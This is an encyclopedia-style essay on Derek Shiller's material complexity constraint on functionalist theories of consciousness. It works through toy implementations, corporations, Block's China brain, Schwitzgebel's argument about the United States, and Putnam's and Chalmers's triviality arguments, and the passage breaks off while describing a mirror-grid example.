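# The material complexity constraint on functionalist theories of consciousness

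## What functionalism claims and what it leaves open

The material complexity constraint is a proposed addition to functionalism, the view that the right functional organisation makes a system conscious, whatever it is made of. Under the constraint, a system can be conscious only if that organisation also relates fairly simply to the system's material parts. Human brains probably meet this condition. Corporations and programs on ordinary computers may not, and if they don't, then under the constraint they aren't conscious, even if their organisation matches a brain's.

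The constraint comes from Derek Shiller, a philosopher at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. His 2023 working paper, *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, listed it among seven candidate constraints, and in 2024 he defended a shortlist of three in the journal *Synthese*.

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition, which comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, and gives as examples the feeling of a scraped knee, the experience of seeing a colour and the taste of chocolate. Consciousness in this sense is different from intelligence or the ability to talk about one's own states, even if people usually have all three.

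Functionalism began as a theory of mental states in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines a pain, a thought or a desire by the role it plays in the system it belongs to, regardless of its internal constitution. In the entry's deliberately simplified example, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that the body has been harmed and a desire for the state to end. It also tends to cause wincing or moaning unless a stronger desire prevents this. Any creature in a state that plays this role is in pain. In humans that state may be a certain kind of neural activity, while in a Martian it could be a state of silicon parts.

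Philosophers call this multiple realisability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains that the correlation between mental types and physical types is then one-to-many. Type identity theory, functionalism's older rival, makes it one-to-one by identifying each kind of experience with a kind of activity in a certain kind of neural circuit. Shiller objects that the brains of dogs, fish and octopuses differ greatly from ours and from one another. We are unlikely to find the same circuits at work in all of them, so an identity theorist seems to rule out from the start that they share our pain. Hilary Putnam, who helped to develop functionalism, took his inspiration from computing, where one program can run on machines with quite different mechanisms.

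A functionalist need not be a materialist. A dualist, who thinks experience is something beyond the physical world, can hold that a law of nature ties experiences to the right organisation, and then faces nearly all the same questions. Computationalism is narrower than functionalism. Dung and Kersten (2024), in *Implementing artificial consciousness*, define it as the claim that implementing the right kinds of computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness.

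### Two unfinished tasks

A functional organisation is a pattern of dependence among a system's inputs, its outputs and the states of its parts. Functionalists hold that the right functional organisation makes a system conscious. To turn this claim into a theory, they have to say which organisation is the right one and what it takes for a physical system to have it. Philosophers call this relation between a physical system and its organisation implementation.

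Most of the work so far has gone into finding the organisation. Global workspace theory, for example, says that the brain contains a number of fairly separate systems that share information through a central store. Whatever enters the store goes out to all of them, and conscious experiences are the contents of the store. Even if this is correct for machines as well as brains, we could not look at a computer and tell whether it was conscious. We would also need a principle for deciding which of the many electrical charges in a memory chip amount to the workspace.

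Dung and Kersten divide the problem in the same way, although they reject Shiller's solution to the part about implementation. Campero and colleagues conclude that whether functionalism is true and whether digital computers can be conscious are separate questions. Someone could hold that consciousness depends on computation alone and still deny that any digital machine could be conscious, for instance because the required computation is analog.

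The question of implementation is still open. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, separate an observer's interpretation of a system from what the system itself implements. Calling a certain voltage in a transistor "1" is a convention, but once engineers have fixed the voltage ranges, whether that voltage opens the gate is a fact about the device. They conclude that a formal match under freely chosen labels is too weak a basis for consciousness. They propose examining how a system's states respond to intervention. This does not assess how simply the organisation relates to the material, so a reader can accept their conclusion and still wonder whether simplicity matters.

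### Implementation as the satisfaction of claims

Shiller's account of implementation, which he calls the Satisfaction Account, starts by treating an organisation as a set of claims. The technique goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who built on work by Frank Ramsey, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the crude theory of pain. One joins all the statements about pain into one long sentence, replaces each mental word with a variable, and asserts that there are states x, y, z and w such that injury tends to cause x, x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning. The resulting sentence contains no mental vocabulary, and a creature has the mental states in question if it has any states that stand in those relations.

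Shiller does the same with parts and their states. A typical claim in his scheme has the form "if part A is in state X, part B is in state Y and input C arrives, then A goes into state U". The letters are generic labels that don't specify what A is or what being in X amounts to. More elaborate claims can join simple ones with "not", "and" and "or", or assign probabilities to the transitions. The full set of claims for a human mind would be far too complicated to write down, but a toy set is easy to write.

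Let part A have two possible states, P and Q, and let part B have two, R and S. There is one input, C. Four claims define the organisation:

1. If B is in R when C arrives, B goes into S and A stays as it was.
2. If B is in S and A is in P when C arrives, B goes into R and A goes into Q.
3. If B is in S and A is in Q when C arrives, B goes into R and A goes into P.
4. As long as C does not arrive, neither part changes.

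Now put two lamps on a desk, with a single button between them. Each press switches the right lamp over, from dark to lit or from lit to dark. It switches the left lamp over as well, but only if the right lamp was lit at the moment of the press. To test the lamps against the claims we first need a carving, a scheme that divides the system into parts and says what counts as each part being in each state. The obvious carving has one part per lamp, with dark and lit as the states. Then we assign the labels. Let A be the left lamp and B the right one, let P and R stand for dark and Q and S for lit, and let C be a press of the button. All four claims come out true, so under this carving the lamps implement the organisation. (An engineer would recognise a counter that runs from zero to three and starts again.)

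Two people, Ann and Ben, can also satisfy the four claims. They are in a room with a bell. Whenever it rings, Ben stands up if he was sitting and sits down if he was standing. Ann changes posture only if Ben was standing when the bell rang. The four claims are true again if A is Ann, B is Ben, C is the bell, and "sitting" and "standing" replace "dark" and "lit". Nobody thinks so small an organisation makes anything conscious, but if a vastly longer list of claims described an organisation that did, then on the functionalist view it would not matter in itself whether lamps or people satisfied the list.

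The claims are conditional, and they must hold for anything that might happen. A video of the desk lamps shows the right sequence of lights, but it fails to meet them because pressing a button does nothing to the lamps on the screen. Campero and colleagues give a larger example from the philosopher Colin Klein, in which a videotape of a person's life can go through the same sequence of states as the life did without computing anything, let alone having a mind.

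### Which carvings count

The carvings so far have been the obvious ones, but the account does not require them. Shiller uses "configuration" to mean the layout of a system's matter before anyone has labelled any of it, and one configuration admits many carvings. Metaphysicians illustrate this freedom with an odd but consistent way of describing cars. An "incar" is an object that is a car for as long as it is inside a garage. When the car leaves the garage, the incar ceases to exist and an "outcar" appears on the driveway.

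The same freedom matters for lamps. A second pair, in the hall, might be wired differently, so that each press changes only one lamp. This pair would go through the four combinations in a different order from the pair on the desk.

| Presses | Desk lamps (left, right) | Hall lamps (left, right) | Do the hall lamps match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark, dark | dark, dark | yes |
| 1 | dark, lit | dark, lit | no |
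| 2 | lit, dark | lit, lit | yes |
| 3 | lit, lit | lit, dark | no |
| 4 | dark, dark | dark, dark | yes |

If each part must be a single lamp, the hall lamps cannot satisfy the four claims however we assign the labels, because the claims require B to change at every press and neither hall lamp does. Suppose instead that we keep the left lamp as A but define B by both lamps, so that B is in state R when they match and in state S when they differ. Then B changes at every press and A changes at every second press, as on the desk, and all four claims are true of the hall lamps.

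In the hall, B is a condition that the pair of lamps meets or fails to meet. It is not a lamp, and it is not obviously a thing of any kind. Shiller calls a carving interpretive if its parts may be conditions of this sort. In a concrete carving, each part has to correspond to a real thing made of some of the system's material. The hall lamps pass under an interpretive carving but fail under a concrete one, unless we count a match between two lamps as an object.

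Shiller does not require carvings to be concrete, because the verdicts would then depend on which things really exist, and metaphysicians are far from agreeing on that. Some hold that only one thing exists, others that any collection of matter makes up an object, even the Eiffel Tower together with your nose. The requirement would also be a problem for anyone who hopes for conscious computers. The parts of a running program are mostly abstractions over the circuitry, so if only concrete carvings were allowed, we would need a theory of which groups of circuits count as objects. Shiller therefore allows interpretive carvings and looks for limits elsewhere.

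The limits concern how many carvings count. On a fully liberal account, one carving and one assignment of labels that make the claims true are enough, however odd the carving is, so the hall lamps implement the organisation without qualification. On a canonical account, only one specified carving counts, and if it treats each lamp as one part, the hall lamps do not implement the organisation. Early functionalists were fairly liberal. Canonical accounts are rare, and the best known is part of integrated information theory. This theory ties consciousness to the irreducible power of a system's parts, taken together, to determine its future states or constrain its past ones, and it includes its own definition of the right way to carve up a system.

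Few people now defend full liberalism, because triviality arguments threaten to show that it would let almost every object implement almost every organisation. Dung and Kersten criticise Shiller's constraints but agree with him that some carvings must not count. Giving up full liberalism doesn't require picking out a single canonical carving. A constraint allows many carvings and excludes others, and the dispute is over how much it should exclude.

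### The constraint and its two companions

Shiller reviewed the limits that other philosophers had suggested and thought they shared a common idea, which he named integrity. An integrity constraint requires the configurations that determine what parts a system has, and what states those parts are in, to cohere in some way that is independent of the roles the parts play.

Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, gives a reason why a functionalist might want such a constraint. A "patterns-first" functionalist looks for mind-like patterns among any objects at all. A "system-first" functionalist starts with systems that are already coherent things and asks which of them have minds. It is then natural to expect the parts of those systems to be coherent things too, with an identity that does not depend on their roles. The right lamp on the desk is such a part.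 The matching of the hall lamps looks much less like one, because we had no reason to single it out until we needed something to play B. This reasoning will not persuade a patterns-first functionalist, and Shiller concedes that computationalists are usually patterns-first.

Material complexity is one way for integrity to fail. It is the intricacy of the scheme that maps the configuration of a system's material to the states of its functional parts. Under the material complexity constraint, a system implements a functional organisation in the way consciousness requires only if that scheme is relatively simple.

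(The working paper has a slip at this point. The sentence that states the constraint speaks of simple relations between configurations and "material parts", but the definition just before it makes clear that the states of the functional parts are what the configuration has to relate to.)

On the desk, looking at the right lamp is enough to tell the state of B. In the hall, one has to compare both lamps, which makes the scheme slightly more complex, though hardly enough to matter. Shiller is concerned with schemes in which explaining why a part counts as being in a given state takes "long chains of reasoning" and many separate facts about the material. He thinks this is true of a corporation but not of an army. The constraint does not mention carbon, cells or life, so a machine could satisfy it. The word "relatively" also leaves the threshold unspecified.

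In the *Synthese* article, Dung and Kersten also discuss two other integrity constraints. Causal integration requires parts to play their roles through their own causal powers. A bomb meets this requirement through its chemistry, but a book does not, because its effects depend on its readers. Continuity requires parts to have an identity that lasts over time independently of their roles. For example, one man was the American commander in chief throughout the First World War, while different people made up the vanguard at different times.

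A system can do well on one constraint and badly on another. The desk lamps have very low material complexity but poor causal integration, since the wiring does all the switching and the lamps only light up, whereas Ann and Ben move themselves. If a caretaker replaced both lamps after every press, the lamps would also fail continuity, but their states would be as easy to read as before. The constraints are harder to separate in more interesting systems. Shiller reports that his most persuasive thought experiments tend to break several candidate constraints at once, and that he has struggled to find cases that isolate a single one and still give him a strong intuition. He also finds the argument from integrity to any particular constraint "somewhat weak". A complicated system that seems plainly unconscious therefore supports the material complexity constraint only to the extent that its complexity,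 rather than some other defect, makes it seem unconscious.

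## Corporations, armies and a nation acting as a brain

Shiller explains material complexity by comparing an army with a multinational corporation. An army's state depends mostly on how many soldiers it has, their arms and equipment, and how well placed they are to reach strategic points. A corporation's state depends on more abstract things, such as its debts, its sales prospects and the promise of its intellectual property. These depend on intentions, expectations and paperwork, which have to be in the right minds, hard disks and filing cabinets. Satellite images would show some of what the army was doing, but to find out how the corporation was doing, someone would have to cross-check its paperwork.

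Dung and Kersten report a similar example from the *Synthese* article. A company's economic health depends on ownership, balances and intellectual property, which relate to physical things only through complicated legal rules.

Shiller mentions bankruptcy as a state that a company is in because of legal filings. A simplified example shows how far such a state is from the company's physical material. Suppose a company called Larkin Toys is bankrupt.

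1. Larkin is bankrupt because a government office holds a bankruptcy filing about it.
2. The document counts as a bankruptcy filing because the law gives that effect to documents of its kind.
3. It is about Larkin because the name on it matches the name on earlier documents, which brought the company into existence.
4. The law and the earlier documents have force because judges, clerks, creditors and many others intend to act on them and expect one another to do the same.
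5. These intentions and expectations are states of people's brains, and the texts are patterns of ink on paper or of magnetism on a disk.

It takes five steps to get from the bankruptcy to the ink and the neurons. A lawyer would split some of these steps and add others, so the exact number isn't important. Several steps also branch. Step 4 depends on a great many people, and reading even one person's intention from a brain would take a long time. By comparison, confirming that a battalion has run out of shells takes two steps, or perhaps three, because we only have to find the trucks that carry its ammunition and look inside.

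### What the corporation can and cannot show

Shiller doesn't turn the comparison into a formal argument, but it is easy to do so:

1. A system is conscious only if it has the right functional organisation under some carving that counts.
2. A carving counts only if a relatively simple scheme leads from the system's material configuration to the states of its functional parts.
3. If a corporation has the right organisation at all, it has it only under carvings into legal and financial states, such as debts and assets.
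4. For those carvings, the scheme is long and intricate.
5. Therefore corporations are not conscious.

The conclusion follows from premise 1, a form of functionalism that allows for a limit on carvings, and premise 2, the material complexity constraint.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook. The constraint excludes particular carvings of a system into parts and states, and a corporation can be carved in more than one way. We could treat each of Larkin's employees as a part, with "talking" and "listening" as the states, and this carving would be about as simple as an army's. If the corporation had the right organisation under this carving, the constraint would not exclude it.

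The story of Larkin's bankruptcy supports premise 4 but not premise 2, which is the one in dispute. To use corporations as evidence for the constraint, we would have to know that they lack consciousness and that their intricate mapping is the reason. Shiller claims neither, and uses the corporation to illustrate high material complexity. He concludes that systems organised in this way "might not be capable of consciousness", and he is ambivalent about how much most of his candidate constraints matter. He recommends treating them as open theories to keep in mind when deciding what sorts of system to build.

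Shiller separates material complexity from another of his candidates, the contrast constraint. Contrast is the degree to which we can tell a system's structures apart by properties other than their functions. The parts of a car have high contrast because we can distinguish them by what they are made of and what they are attached to. In a handful of dice, the group that will land on six if thrown in a certain way has very low contrast, because we could pick it out only by following the physics of the throw. Shiller's other example of low contrast is a company whose staff work in a shared office. They may talk to people from other firms as often as to one another, and something subtle, such as an entry in the payroll software, marks them as colleagues.

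He concedes that the two ideas are closely related. Contrast concerns how plainly a structure shows in the system, while material complexity concerns how long it takes to explain the structure in terms of material objects. But neither determines the other. Suppose a list on the office wall settles who works for whom. The firms still have low contrast, but the scheme is short because we only need to read the list. If each firm has its own building and uniform, anyone can see at a glance who belongs to which, but finding out whether a firm is bankrupt takes as many steps as before.

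### Does the comparison hold up?

Armies depend on law and paperwork too. Putting on a uniform doesn't make anyone a soldier, and a captain outranks a private because of a signed commission. If a general signs a surrender at noon, the army's people, arms and positions are the same a minute later, but its state has changed in a way that a satellite might not pick up for hours. Some states of a corporation, such as whether its furnaces are lit, are easy to see. Shiller leaves room for this by writing that an army's state is "mostly" straightforward. But if we divided an army into units that are at war, under orders or in breach of them, it would do about as badly as Larkin Toys. The contrast between armies and corporations comes from the states that people usually ask about in each case.

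A second difficulty is that a corporation's states depend on the minds of its members, which gives us another reason, unrelated to complexity, to doubt that it has experiences of its own. *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (Schwitzgebel 2016) mentions the system made up of a car and its driver. The driver is presumably conscious, but hardly anyone would say that the car and driver together have a further consciousness. This system's states relate to its material in a simple way. It seems to lack a mind of its own because a conscious person inside it is in charge, and the same may be true of a corporation.

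Corporations may also lack the right organisation. If consciousness requires a global workspace, for instance, ordinary functionalism already implies that a firm without one isn't conscious, and the material complexity constraint doesn't change that result. A better test of the constraint would be a group of people stipulated to have a brain's organisation.

### Block's nation

The philosopher Ned Block invented such a group to object to functionalism. *The China Brain* (Block, 1978) begins with a robot that looks like you from the outside but has a group of little men living in its hollow head. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights inside the head, and buttons there drive the muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter that stands for the state of the whole system.

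The men work from a machine table, which lists the output a system produces and the state it goes into next for every combination of current state and input. Each man looks after one square of the table. One of them, for example, acts only when the card shows G and light 17 comes on. He then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. None of the men needs much intelligence, but if the table describes you adequately, the robot as a whole behaves as you would.

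Block then replaces the men with the people of China, then about a billion. Each has a two-way radio, and satellites visible from all over the country display the letter that used to be on the card. For an hour, the nation and its satellites serve as an external brain for the robot body. Functionalism implies that this system has experiences like yours. Block thinks there is at least a prima facie doubt that it has any. He named this the absent qualia argument, after the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience.

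Block argues that we should not deny the nation a mind just because it would be far too slow to hold a conversation. We can imagine intelligent beings so slow that we see them move only in time-lapse films. He is also wary of relying on intuition, because a brain, a lump of "quivering gray stuff", is no more plausible as a seat of experience than a crowd of little men. But we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, and we have no such knowledge about the nation. Its screams and winces are poor evidence, because people designed it to mimic us. Block concludes that functionalists need to give us a reason to believe a doctrine with such an odd consequence.

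In Shiller's version of the case, each citizen stands for one neuron. When that neuron would fire, the citizen radios the people who stand for neighbouring neurons, and they work out from the calls they receive whether to "fire" as well. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* also describes the case at the level of neurons. It grants that China has too few people and that the citizens would get bored and careless, but still treats the case as intelligible.

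The two versions have different mappings. With one citizen per neuron, we can tell whether a neuron is firing by checking whether its citizen is making calls. This mapping is about as short as it could be, so the material complexity constraint does not exclude the nation.

Block's original version is a less clear case. If the organisation that matters is the machine table itself, the mapping is about as simple as it could be, because the letter in the sky is the state. But if consciousness requires an organisation with many parts, each in its own state, as global workspace theory suggests, we would need an enormous codebook to extract the states of all those parts from a single symbol. The constraint might therefore exclude the original nation but allow the retold one, even though both behave in the same way.

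The original also needs far more people. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland put the minimum at a one followed by thirty million zeros. A machine table needs at least one square for every joint state of the system's parts. Ten parts that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states, and a hundred million have roughly as many as the Churchlands' figure. The neuron version needs only one person per neuron, or about a hundred billion people. The Churchlands argued that nobody can picture the larger crowd, so we shouldn't put much trust in a feeling that it lacks experience. This objection is weaker when applied to the smaller crowd.

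If the material complexity constraint doesn't exclude the nation, a functionalist who wants to exclude it needs another constraint. In a working paper, Shiller suggests contiguity, a requirement that the material underlying any one part be connected. Citizens with radios are scattered across a country, so the material of a functional part made up of many citizens isn't connected. He adds that the human brain might also fail this requirement, depending on how one states it.

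The nation with one citizen per neuron also seems to do well on causal integration and continuity, the two constraints that Shiller defended alongside material complexity in *Synthese*. It is fairly well integrated because the citizens make the calls themselves, and it has continuity because each citizen keeps the same post for the whole hour. Someone who adopted only those three constraints would therefore have to accept that the nation could be conscious. Those who find this absurd may have another requirement in mind, which might also explain why they find conscious corporations absurd, or they may doubt functionalism itself, as Block did.

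### Is the United States conscious?

Block assumed that a conscious nation is absurd. Schwitzgebel (2014) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that materialists should accept that at least one existing nation is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel starts with two imaginary species. The supersquids of Sirius have brains spread through a thousand tentacles. Their nerves carry light, and they can detach their limbs and send them hunting across the sea while signals between the limbs keep each squid's thinking unified. Supersquids have art, language and philosophers of mind. He thinks denying them consciousness because their bodies are in separate pieces would be a prejudice, which he calls contiguism. The example is awkward for the contiguity constraint, because if one of a squid's functional parts spanned two limbs, the constraint would count against the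 squid's consciousness as soon as it detached either limb.

The other species, the antheads of Antares, look like woolly mammoths and converse very well. Each has ten million insects in place of neurons. An anthead can appreciate Shakespeare, though none of its insects know who Shakespeare was. A materialist who accepts that antheads are conscious accepts that a group can be conscious. Most materialists also think rabbits are conscious, so the group need not be especially intelligent.

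Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually cite as making brains special. One is the amount of information that its members exchange. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. The United States had about 3 × 10^8 people when he wrote, and a human eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. People spend most of their time in surroundings that other people have shaped. If only one three-hundredth of what reaches those cells counts as communication between people, the total is again 10^14. The country also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself. Its army goes around mountains, its Census Bureau counts the population, and its State Department announces its positions.

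Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional, and he allows that it may count against materialism or against our ability to settle such questions. He also invites materialists to find a plausible criterion that humans meet and the United States doesn't. Material complexity looks like a candidate, but it would divide his evidence into two kinds. An army's movement around a mountain is easy to identify from a material description, but an official position on another country's nuclear programme is as hard to identify that way as Larkin's bankruptcy. A defender of the constraint would have to show that the features relevant to consciousness are all like the official position. Schwitzgebel's main argument concerns people and the signals that pass between them, and on that description the United States looks a good deal like Block's nation.

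His reply to Andy Clark's suggestion that consciousness requires fast, synchronised signalling applies to criteria of this sort in general. If we met people who were outwardly just like us but turned out to lack the required architecture, we would need a principled reason to say that they had no experiences. The same goes for material complexity. Few of us would conclude that a charming visitor from Antares had no experiences because its wiring turned out to be tangled. Shiller offers his idea of integrity as the principled reason, but says that it gives only weak support to any one constraint.

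Schwitzgebel discusses some objections about the role of the members' minds. Fred Dretske proposed that a conscious being's representations can't depend on the conscious states of others, just as a column of mercury doesn't acquire a mind when we call it a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answers that the people who use a thermometer are outside it, whereas citizens are parts of their country. David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a country's cleverness may come mostly from the cleverness of its people and only slightly from the relations between them. Schwitzgebel illustrates the idea's appeal by imagining an anthead with two intelligent pilots in its hump. He replies that much of a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also belong to one subsystem, which passes on its results. He adds that two pilots who talk to each other exchange very little information, while hundreds of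 millions of people exchange a vast amount.

### Conscious parts

An older way to exclude conscious groups is to forbid conscious beings from having conscious parts. Hilary Putnam stipulated that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that can feel pain separately, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single subject of pain. Schwitzgebel points out that Putnam's only argument for the ban was the apparent absurdity of a swarm that feels pain. Block objected that tiny conscious creatures might enter your brain and each take over the work of a neuron. Under Putnam's ban you would then lose consciousness, while still behaving normally and insisting that you were awake.

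François Kammerer proposed a narrower principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). According to Kammerer, a group that behaves as though it were conscious isn't conscious if that behavior depends on some members having jobs that require them to think consciously about the group. An accountant at Larkin Toys can't do her job without thinking about Larkin, so the principle excludes the company. It doesn't exclude the antheads, whose insects have no notion of the animal they live in, or a brain with Block's tiny creatures in it. It also doesn't seem to exclude the nation with one citizen per neuron, since the citizens only have to keep track of radio calls.

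The principles mentioned so far lead to different conclusions on three of the cases, assuming an ordinary human brain passes the material complexity and contiguity tests.

| System | Material complexity | Contiguity | Putnam's ban | Kammerer's principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkin Toys, by its legal and financial states | rules it out | rules it out | rules it out | rules it out |
| Nation with one citizen per neuron | permits it | rules it out | rules it out | permits it |
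| Car with its driver | permits it | permits it | rules it out | rules it out |

Kammerer's principle and the material complexity constraint give the same result for the corporation and the nation, so neither case can show which is right. They differ on the car with its driver, where Kammerer's principle gives the answer most people would expect. The constraint states only a necessary condition, so this difference doesn't refute it, and some other principle could settle the case of the car. But anyone who accepts Kammerer's principle doesn't also need material complexity to explain why corporations seem unconscious.

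Schwitzgebel has several objections to the principle. He imagines Leo, who works for a conscious group and manages its video feeds from part of the Tonga Trench. On Monday, Leo doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday, he finds out and carries on as before. On Wednesday, he is depressed and about to stop, but continues because he realises that the group would no longer see the trench. On one reading, Leo's job now requires him to think about the group, so the group stops seeing the trench on Wednesday and starts again on Thursday, when he feels better. Nothing the group does or reports changes over those days. Kammerer could define "requires" more strictly, but if the definition is too strict, no group will meet his condition.

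Schwitzgebel thinks that similar cases will arise for any theory that allows consciousness to appear or disappear while the organisation of the whole stays the same. The material complexity constraint is such a theory. For example, a government could double the number of steps behind every bankruptcy without changing anything Larkin does.

Kammerer defends his principle on grounds of simplicity, arguing that we shouldn't ascribe consciousness to a thing if the mental states of others already explain its behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that group-level explanations are often simpler. For example, an army might land at one place rather than another because it offers the clearest path to the capital, and explaining what moved each general, sergeant and private would take vastly longer. Shiller has a different kind of simplicity in mind. "Larkin cut its prices because it was short of cash" is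 a short and possibly excellent explanation, although it would take a long account to connect Larkin's cash position to the ink and the neurons. A corporation can thus be easy to understand as a single agent and still have high material complexity.

Philosophers who accept that groups can be agents disagree about whether they can have experiences. Pettit, in *Consciousness Incorporated*, holds that when a group incorporates as an agent, there are good grounds for recognising a new subject with relatively independent beliefs, desires and intentions. *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019) reads him as also endorsing some mild form of group consciousness, but finds his exact commitments unclear. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, accepts group agents but tentatively argues from integrated information theory that they have no phenomenal consciousness. *What it might be like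 to be a group agent* responds that this conclusion is premature, because groups could in principle integrate information to the necessary degree. None of these positions depends on how simply a group's states relate to its material.

### What people say about groups

Several of these arguments assume that conscious groups are absurd, and some researchers have tested whether people in general share that view. In a 2008 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, people rated it natural to say that a corporation intends or believes something, but much less natural to say that it feels something. Mark Phelan, Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols (2013) questioned whether such answers are about groups at all, arguing that people who hear about a company's state of mind tend to think of the individuals in it. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010) compared people in the United States and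 Hong Kong and found that the reluctance to ascribe experiences to groups is partly cultural.

These results don't support the material complexity constraint. A corporation's beliefs and any feelings it had would be equally remote from its material, since both would depend on the same memos, minutes and minds. If people were responding to that remoteness, they should be equally reluctant to ascribe either. To test the constraint, a survey would have to ask about the same mental state while varying the mapping between that state and the material. For example, it could ask whether Block's nation feels pain, telling half the participants that the nation has one citizen per neuron and the other half that it uses a single letter in the sky and a codebook.

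## The wall and the mirror grid, or why some mappings must be excluded

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam turned against the functionalism he had helped to develop. In an appendix, he claimed to prove that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If he was right, and implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, as computationalists think, then a rock has a mind. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers rejected the proof but concluded from it that philosophers needed a stricter account of implementation.

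Putnam starts with automata that have no inputs, so each state has exactly one successor. One such automaton has three states and goes from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. To find it in a rock between 12:00 and 12:06, we proceed as follows.

1. Consider the rock's total physical state at each moment, down to the last detail. Putnam argues that this state never recurs, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing the rock.
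2. Cut the six minutes into six equal intervals. Let r1 be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, r2 the collection for the second, and so on up to r6. Since no total state recurs, the collections don't overlap.
3. Define a new physical state, a, as "r1 or r4". Define b as "r2 or r5", and c as "r3 or r6".
4. Let a stand for A, b for B and c for C.
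5. Read off the transitions. The rock goes through a, b, c, a, b, c, just as the automaton does when it starts in A.

The argument doesn't depend on the rock or on the number three. With shorter intervals and a longer list, we can use the same method to find an automaton with as many states as a brain. Chalmers thinks some critics misread Putnam when they complained that the rock's states change their meaning with the time of day. The clock only helps us pick out r1, which is a collection of physical conditions like any other.

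John Searle made a similar argument in 1990, in less detail. He wrote that, under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He concluded that a computational description is always relative to an observer and that computation isn't intrinsic to physics.

Putnam's argument relies on the fully liberal account of implementation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) describes as initially attractive but widely rejected. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen philosophers who have replied to arguments of this kind, starting with Jerry Fodor in 1981.

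### What the rock would have done

Chalmers's main objection is that claims like "if the rock is in a, it goes into b" are far too easy to satisfy if we read them as mere records of what happened. Koons and Pruss point out that the moon would then count as having a human-level mind, because a claim about what follows an input can't be false of something that never receives the input. Chalmers therefore requires that the system would go into b however it came to be in a.

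Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock might have gone from r1 into a state outside both r2 and r5. Putnam did argue that being in state a determines the move to state b, but his argument also takes as given everything that reaches the rock from outside during the next minute. Chalmers replies that this is no more interesting than saying that if we fix the rock's next state, its next state is fixed.

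The other failure concerns states the automaton never enters. Suppose our automaton has a fourth state, D, from which it would go to A. A run that starts in A never reaches D, so the recipe assigns no state of the rock to D, and nothing about the rock makes it true that D would lead to A. Putnam has matched one run of the automaton and left out the rest of its structure. Chalmers thinks Searle's wall almost certainly fails for the same reason.

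He then shows that a rock needs only a clock and a dial to pass. A clock is any component that reliably goes through a sequence of different states, and a dial is any component that stays where it is set. Radioactive decay could serve as the clock, and scratches on the surface as the dial. Suppose the dial is at 1. We map the first tick with the dial at 1 to A, the second to B, the third to C, the fourth to A, and so on. We then map the first tick with the dial at 2 to D, the second to A and the third to B. Now all the conditions hold. Had the dial started at 2, the rock would have been in D and then gone to A. This way, a rock with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, provided the clock never runs out of new states.

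Chalmers accepts the result but attributes it to the automata's lack of inputs. Without inputs, an automaton can only follow a fixed sequence of states that ends in a loop, or one of a few such sequences, much like a wind-up toy. A mind can move from the same state to different ones, depending on what happens to it.

Inputs do exclude the rock, because its clock ticks in the same way whether or not input C arrives. The four claims about the desk lamps require B to change whenever C arrives and nothing to change otherwise, and no mapping can make the rock meet both requirements. But a tally counter, the kind that ushers use to count people through a door, satisfies all four claims. Suppose a click is C, B is in state S when the total is odd, and A is in state Q when the total leaves a remainder of two or three on division by four. Each click then changes A and B exactly as a button press changes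 the lamps, whatever total the counter starts from.

The counter works because it keeps track of its inputs. Chalmers proves more generally that any system with a dial and a complete record of its inputs implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. In his example, a machine that answers zero to every number would, if given a record and a dial, also implement an automaton that checks whether each number is prime and then answers zero regardless. Likewise, two people who behave alike would have the same mind if each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

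### Parts in separate places

Chalmers doesn't forbid odd states such as "r1 or r4" or "leaves a remainder of two or three", because he sees no suitable objective line between natural and unnatural states, and one is needed if having a mind is an objective matter. Shiller reads this as the objection that naturalness comes in degrees, with no obvious threshold, while people tend to think of consciousness as all or nothing. He answers that physicalist functionalists may have to accept that consciousness is vague anyway. Material complexity also comes in degrees, so a defender of that constraint needs the same answer.

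Chalmers instead changes the type of automaton, to what he calls a combinatorial state automaton. Its overall state is a list of component states, and each component's next state may depend on all the others. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical region for each component, and the right transitions must follow from every combination of component states, including combinations that never occur. These requirements exclude the tally counter, since we read both A and B off the same total. They also exclude the rock with a clock and a dial. Ann and Ben, who stand up and sit down at the sound of a bell, still count as an implementation.

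Chalmers concedes that the rule about regions may be too strict. It excludes computers with virtual memory, which store the value of a single component in different places at different times, depending on where there is room. It also excludes the hall lamps, where A was the left lamp and B was whether the two lamps matched, because the left lamp helps determine the state of both parts. Shiller worries that we don't know how to divide the human brain into functional parts, and that the parts that matter might overlap in their material. The rule would then imply that we are not conscious.

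### The mirror grid

It may also be too lenient. Shiller describes a grid of mirrors, each marked with a different number, facing another large mirror. As light goes back and forth, each cell of the grid shows a reflection of the whole grid, then a reflection that contains that reflection, and so on. At any moment, each cell's image depends on its own number and on the entire history of the grid.

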